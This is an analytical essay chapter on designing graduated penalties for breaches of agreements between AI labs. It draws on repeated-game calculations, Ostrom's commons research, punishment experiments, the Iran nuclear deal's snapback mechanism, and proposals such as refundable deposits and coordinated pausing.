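Once a panel or the labs themselves conclude that someone probably broke an agreement, they have to choose a penalty. A graduated response starts with a small penalty and increases it with the strength of the evidence, the harm or repetition. Starting small helps keep tempers down, but the main reason for it, which comes from the alarm model, is that false alarms lead to penalties for honest labs too. A penalty should therefore be no larger than is needed to deter breaches.

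### The shortest punishment that deters

Take the alarm used earlier, which sounds in 5 percent of rounds when both labs are honest and in 60 percent when one cheats, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose that after an alarm both labs defect for T rounds and then return to cooperation. Let V be the average payoff per round while the agreement stands. Each round of punishment brings a lab 1 instead of V, so the whole punishment, discounted to the round of the alarm, costs

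X = (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(V − 1)

Honest labs set off the alarm in one cooperative round out of twenty, so

V = 3 − 0.05X

With three rounds of punishment, the sum in brackets is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. Solving the two equations gives V − 1 = 2/(1 + 0.05 × 2.439), so V is about 2.78 and X about 4.35. A lab that cheats once gains 2 points but raises the chance of punishment by 55 percentage points. Its expected loss is 0.55 × 4.35, or 2.39 points, which is more than it gains.

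| Rounds of mutual defection after an alarm | Expected loss from cheating once | Deters a gain of 2? | Value of cooperation per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | No | (2.91) |
| 2 | 1.73 | No | (2.84) |
| 3 | 2.39 | Yes | 2.78 |
| 4 | 2.95 | Yes | 2.73 |
| Permanent | 6.83 | Yes | 2.38 |

The values in brackets are what the labs would earn by keeping the agreement in cases where they would actually break it. In practice, permanent retaliation deters cheating no better than three rounds of retaliation, and each lab earns 0.4 points a round less under it. The labs could do slightly better than with three rounds by defecting for two and then drawing lots, with a 40 percent chance of a third. That would bring them to 2.82, the most that any symmetric punishment can achieve with this alarm, but most companies would be reluctant to explain a randomly chosen punishment to their boards.

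A lab doesn't know exactly how patient its rival is. If the discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the expected loss from three rounds would fall to 1.96 and the agreement would fail. Adding a fourth round would prevent this, and it seems sensible because labs that turn out to be patient would lose only 0.05 points a round.

The right penalty length also depends on how much the violator gains from the breach. One round is enough to deter a breach that gains half a point, but deterring one that gains 5 points takes eleven rounds. A single fixed penalty will therefore be too harsh for minor breaches or too weak for serious ones.

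Better evidence raises the agreement's value more than fine-tuning the length of punishment does. Suppose the labs investigate each alarm with a second test, which confirms 80 percent of alarms caused by real breaches and 10 percent of false alarms, and punish only when the test confirms the alarm. Punishment then follows 0.5 percent of honest rounds instead of 5 percent, and 48 percent of breaches instead of 60 percent. Three rounds of defection are still enough to deter cheating, and the agreement's value rises to 2.98 a round. This assumes that the second test is quick and cheap, and that its errors are independent of the alarm's.

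People seem to understand the value of checking before they punish. In the experiment reported in *Self governance in noisy social dilemmas*, most participants paid a modest fee for better information about what others had done. Those who didn't pay rarely punished anyone, and the group did better when members paid for the information themselves.

### Small penalties among neighbours

The best-known evidence for graduated penalties comes from people who share water, fish and grazing land. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that long-lasting arrangements of this kind had in common. One was that penalties should depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, and be imposed by other users or by officials who answer to them. In the Japanese villages she described, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules might demand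 some saké, while the village reserved ostracism and banishment for the worst cases. A small penalty showed the offender that somebody was watching and reassured everyone else that they weren't the only ones obeying.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked the principles against 77 cases from other researchers' work. Only 36 gave enough information about graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities with such sanctions, 13 managed their resource successfully, compared with 4 of the 16 without them. An association this strong would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Monitoring by people who belonged to the community or answered to it had a much stronger link with success, since it was present in 27 successes and only one failure.

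These figures show an association, and the cause could run the other way, because a community that works well can maintain almost any system of penalties. Graduated sanctions also have to be enforced. Cox and colleagues cite three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had them on paper, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well. In a district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to spend their time negotiating a consensus over water rather than imposing penalties. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, which follows European commons over several centuries, found that communities free to govern themselves used fewer sanctions, and that graduated sanctions seem to have mattered less than Ostrom suggested.

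Two rival labs resemble the farming villages Ostrom studied in that they deal with each other repeatedly and some of their breaches will be accidents. Otherwise the comparison is weak. A farmer who takes too much water faces many neighbours, none of whom is trying to put the farmer out of business, and one night's extra water doesn't give anyone control of the valley. A lab faces a single accuser, a rival that profits from its embarrassment. Ostrom's work therefore supports small penalties for small or accidental breaches, with good monitoring in place first, but it offers little guidance on deterring a company that could gain a decisive lead by cheating once.

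### When honest people are punished

Ambrus and Greiner (2012), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, tested penalties under conditions closer to the alarm model. They put 339 students in groups of three for 50 rounds. Each round, every student received 20 tokens and either kept them all or contributed them all to the group. A contribution paid 10 tokens to each member, so the contributor lost 10 but the group as a whole gained 10. In half of the treatments, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the public record as a refusal. A real refusal always appeared correctly.

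After seeing the records, students in some groups could pay to punish one another. Under regular punishment, each token spent took 3 tokens from the target, up to the target's earnings that round. Under strong punishment, each token spent took 6, without that limit. The table gives averages per person per round, after subtracting the costs of punishing and being punished.

| Punishment available | Contributed, accurate records | Earned, accurate records | Contributed, 10% errors | Earned, 10% errors |
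|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

When records were accurate, earnings rose with the severity of the punishment. When records contained errors, regular punishment more than doubled contributions but left people poorer than if they had been unable to punish. This loss is statistically significant in the regression but not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Part of the reason for the loss is that contributors who were punished became less likely to contribute in the next round. Contributors whose records were wrong reacted less strongly, but they too contributed less after a heavier punishment.

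Regular punishment, the middle option, did worst, which seems to count against mild penalties. But the students with strong punishment used it less. They spent 0.65 tokens a round and took about 3.9 from their targets, while those with regular punishment spent 1.45 and took about 4.4. The threat alone kept most people contributing. This is consistent with a scheme that has a frightening maximum penalty but seldom uses it. The experiment didn't test such a scheme, because the students couldn't check a record before punishing and no rule tied the penalty to repeated offences.

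The experiment also removed most of the risk of retaliation, which labs would face. The computer showed group members anonymously and in a new random order each round, so a student couldn't easily take revenge on a particular punisher, whereas a lab knows who punished it. In a later experiment, Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, let groups decide on punishment by majority vote. Cooperation and earnings were higher than when individuals punished on their own, whether or not the records contained errors. Two labs can't form a majority, but an outside panel could make the decision instead of the lab with the grievance.

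### The Iran deal and its one large penalty

In the Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China agreed to ease sanctions. The deal set out several steps for discussing a breach, followed by a single United Nations penalty known as snapback.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and attached its text, sets out the procedure for complaints. A government could take a complaint to a Joint Commission of the parties, which had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and either side could ask three advisers for a non-binding opinion, which the commission had 5 days to consider. If the complaint was still unresolved, the government that made it could stop keeping its own promises "in whole or in part", notify the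 Security Council, or both.

After a notification, the UN Security Council had 30 days to vote to continue sanctions relief. Otherwise, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions all came back. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but under snapback any permanent member could veto the continuation of relief instead. On paper, the whole process took at most 65 days unless the parties agreed to extend it.

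Snapback was hard to block, but it would restore the same UN sanctions whether Iran had slightly exceeded one limit or abandoned all of them. Iran had also said it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. A government faced with a modest breach could therefore either end the deal or leave the UN sanctions unused. The right to suspend promises "in part" allowed a smaller response. European governments did something similar in October 2023, when they kept national sanctions because of Iran's breaches, but the deal had largely collapsed by then.

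The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. A year later Iran began its own graduated response, exceeding the limits step by step. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute process on 14 January 2020, and on 4 February the parties extended it indefinitely, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, arguing in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution gave it this right even though it had left the deal. Most of the Council disagreed. An agreement between labs should settle beforehand whether a party that has left, or is in breach, can still demand a penalty.

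Meanwhile, monitoring shrank as Iran ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021 and removed surveillance cameras the next year. In June 2025, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the inspectors. By August 2025, Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025).

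The three European governments then offered to postpone snapback if Iran restored access, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The offer was the kind of intermediate step the deal had lacked, but it came very late. Their right to use snapback would expire on 18 October, and they wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They notified the Council on 28 August, relying on the dispute process they had opened in 2020, according to the United Nations (2025). In September, Iran reached an understanding with the IAEA on how inspections might resume, but without deadlines. A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed by four votes to nine, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations.

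IAEA inspectors have not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the agency's board meeting in November 2026, the United States and the three European governments said it had lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The missing stock includes 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade and which inspectors should normally check every month. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began and have never seen it.

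Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Iran has also complained that information from inspections might leak, after Washington offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back.

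This loss of access began with the war in June 2025, not with snapback. Snapback didn't restore access, and it left the Europeans with less to offer, because they could cancel the penalty on their own only during the 30 days. Lifting the sanctions now requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. Labs can avoid part of this problem by setting a fixed end date for each penalty and never suspending monitoring as a penalty.

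### A ladder for cross-lab evaluation

Suppose labs A and B agree to test each other's models, and each promises to submit the same version it sells. Lab A sends B's model 500 registered requests that it should refuse, and the model refuses 94 percent of them. A month later, the version on sale refuses 88 percent of the same requests. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a thousand. Lab B may have submitted a version made more cautious for the test, but it may also have updated the model since, or a customer setting may have changed.

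The table shows how the labs could respond. It is an illustration, and its thresholds and time limits would need adjusting to the agreement.

| Step | Evidence required | Time limit | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | One unexplained result | B replies within 5 working days | A accepts the explanation and both labs file it |
| Joint retest | B's reply is missing or doesn't account for the result | 10 working days | The gap disappears, or both agree on its cause |
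| Third-party finding | The retest repeats the gap, or B refuses to take part | 20 working days | The panel finds no breach, or finds an accident that B has already put right |
| Suspension of B's access to A's models | The panel finds a breach that B should have prevented | 30 days, or 90 for a second breach within two years | Access returns automatically on the last day |
| Publication | A deliberate breach, a second breach within two years, or failure to correct the first | B gets 10 working days to add its reply | The panel publishes B's correction just as prominently |
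| Exit | A deliberate breach that caused serious harm, or a third breach within two years | 60 days' notice | B may reapply after six months, following an outside audit |

In the example, lab A would first ask whether B had changed the model. If B said it hadn't, the labs would rerun the 500 requests on both the archived test version and the version on sale, with identical settings. If the gap remained, the panel would examine B's release records to find out whether B ever sold the version it submitted. A bad update would count as an accident, but if B had built the submitted version only for the test, the breach would be deliberate and the panel could go straight to publication as well as suspension.

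The private query is worth having even if most suspicions prove unfounded, because it takes little effort and lets B correct a mistake without admitting fault, as the Soviet Union did with the net over its test silo. The query needs a time limit because a lab with something to hide will otherwise keep asking for more time. If B misses a deadline, the case should move to the next stage automatically, but silence alone shouldn't count as proof of a breach.

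Suspension is one-sided in this design. If Lab B breaks the rules, it loses the right to test Lab A's models but must still let A test B's models. This penalizes the lab that broke the rules and lets A check whether B has fixed the problem. The labs continue to warn each other about incidents at every step, including after exit.

The labs should distinguish between two kinds of escalation. Within a single case, the response grows stronger as the evidence improves. Across cases, it grows stronger with repeated breaches. Even a first breach, once confirmed, must carry a penalty large enough to deter it. If the labs let every first offence off with a warning, they would give each other a chance to cheat without penalty, much as tit-for-two-tats does. That may be tolerable for a few extra test questions, but not for a falsified model.

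### Deposits and pauses

Losing access to a rival's models for thirty days may not hurt a lab much, especially under a narrow agreement that mostly gives each lab what it could buy anyway. The labs could add a financial penalty. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), each player can pay a sum to a neutral intermediary after every round. The intermediary returns the money when the game ends, except to the first player who broke the agreement or stopped paying.

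The paper addresses agreements with a known last round. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A deposit replaces the threat of punishment in later rounds.

Three rounds are enough to show this with the payoffs used above. Each lab deposits 0.4 points after the first round and 1.6 after the second, and gets 2 back at the end. In the last round, a lab that keeps the agreement earns 3 and recovers 2, which equals the 5 it could get by cheating. In the second round, keeping the agreement is worth

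3 − 1.6 + 0.9 × (3 + 2) = 5.9

Cheating is worth 5 now and 1 in the last round, which is also 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9. These are the smallest deposits that work, and slightly larger ones would make the labs strictly prefer to comply. Because the money earns no interest, the deposits cost each lab 0.22 points in present value. The labs would still be better off making them, since three rounds of cooperation are worth 8.13 and three rounds of mutual defection are worth 2.71.

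Salizzoni and colleagues prove that deposits can support cooperation in a wide range of games if the game lasts long enough. Players choose whether to pay at every stage, and only the intermediary has to commit in advance. It must observe what everyone did, keep the money safe and follow the refund rule.

The first of those duties is the difficult one for AI, because in the model everyone sees every action without error. With an alarm followed by a retest, as above, a breach raises the chance of forfeiture from 0.5 percent to 48 percent. The deposit therefore has to be at least 1/0.475, or about 2.1, times what the breach is worth. For a secret head start worth $1 billion, the lab would have to leave $2.1 billion with the intermediary. The largest companies could afford that, but smaller ones might not, and governments would worry about who could seize the account. The labs also have to decide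 who gets forfeited money, which the paper leaves open, mentioning the other players as one possibility. Paying the accuser would reward false accusations, so a fund for safety research would be a better choice.

An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, would stop dangerous work instead of imposing fines. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would resume once they had analysed the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor or law.

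The trigger in this scheme is a dangerous model rather than a breach. A developer that reports bad news therefore doesn't fall behind while its rivals carry on. But every false alarm harms all the developers, as it does when any one alarm can end several linked agreements. If a lab's model failed a test, its rivals would have a strong interest in disputing the result. The arrangement would also raise antitrust questions.

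Pausing would fit better on the ladder of responses as a brief precaution. If a retest suggests that a model is dangerous, its developer could pause the affected work while the panel investigates. Other labs would pause only if the panel found the same problem in their models. A lab could accept such a pause without admitting a breach.

### How a lab could beat the ladder

A lab that knows the thresholds can stay just below them. It might send slightly too many questions each month, or commit one small breach and wait for its record to clear. If the rules excused one breach every ten rounds, a lab could cheat that often and gain 0.2 points a round on average, while its rival lost 0.3. Random retests would help because a lab can't plan around them. A running total of unexplained results would also help if it faded slowly instead of resetting on a known date. Some breaches would still be missed,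 but those too small to add up to anything probably aren't worth a dispute.

People can also come to see a financial penalty as the price of breaking a rule. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. Apparently they had felt guilty about imposing on the staff, and the fine made them feel they were paying for a service. A rich lab might see a forfeited deposit the same way. To prevent this, the agreement could require the lab to undo the breach as well as pay, for example by withdrawing a model it trained on test answers. Suspending repeat offenders for longer each time would also help, because a lab would find it harder to budget for escalating penalties.

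The most serious weakness is delay. The first three steps of the ladder take up to 35 working days, or seven weeks. If a lab can cheat for three rounds in that time, it gains 2 + 1.8 + 1.62, or 5.42 points. Three rounds of mutual defection would take back only 4.35, even if punishment were certain. Timetables can also slip. Under the Iran deal, more than five and a half years passed between the opening of the dispute process and the notification that triggered snapback. A rival's catch-up time can shrink during a pause, so a seven-week limit that is safe at the start may be too long a year later.

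The labs can shorten the process for serious cases. A suspected secret training run could go to the panel on the first day, with the computing records frozen and the run stopped until the panel rules. If the suspicion proves false, the agreement could compensate the accused lab for the lost days.

Some breaches would still be too valuable for any penalty to deter. With the alarm described above, even permanent retaliation deters only breaches that gain a lab up to 6.8 points, and a lab that believed one secret model would settle the race would expect to gain far more from it. The labs need controls that prevent this kind of breach, such as limits on how chips connect, because by the time a panel reports there may be nobody left who can punish it.
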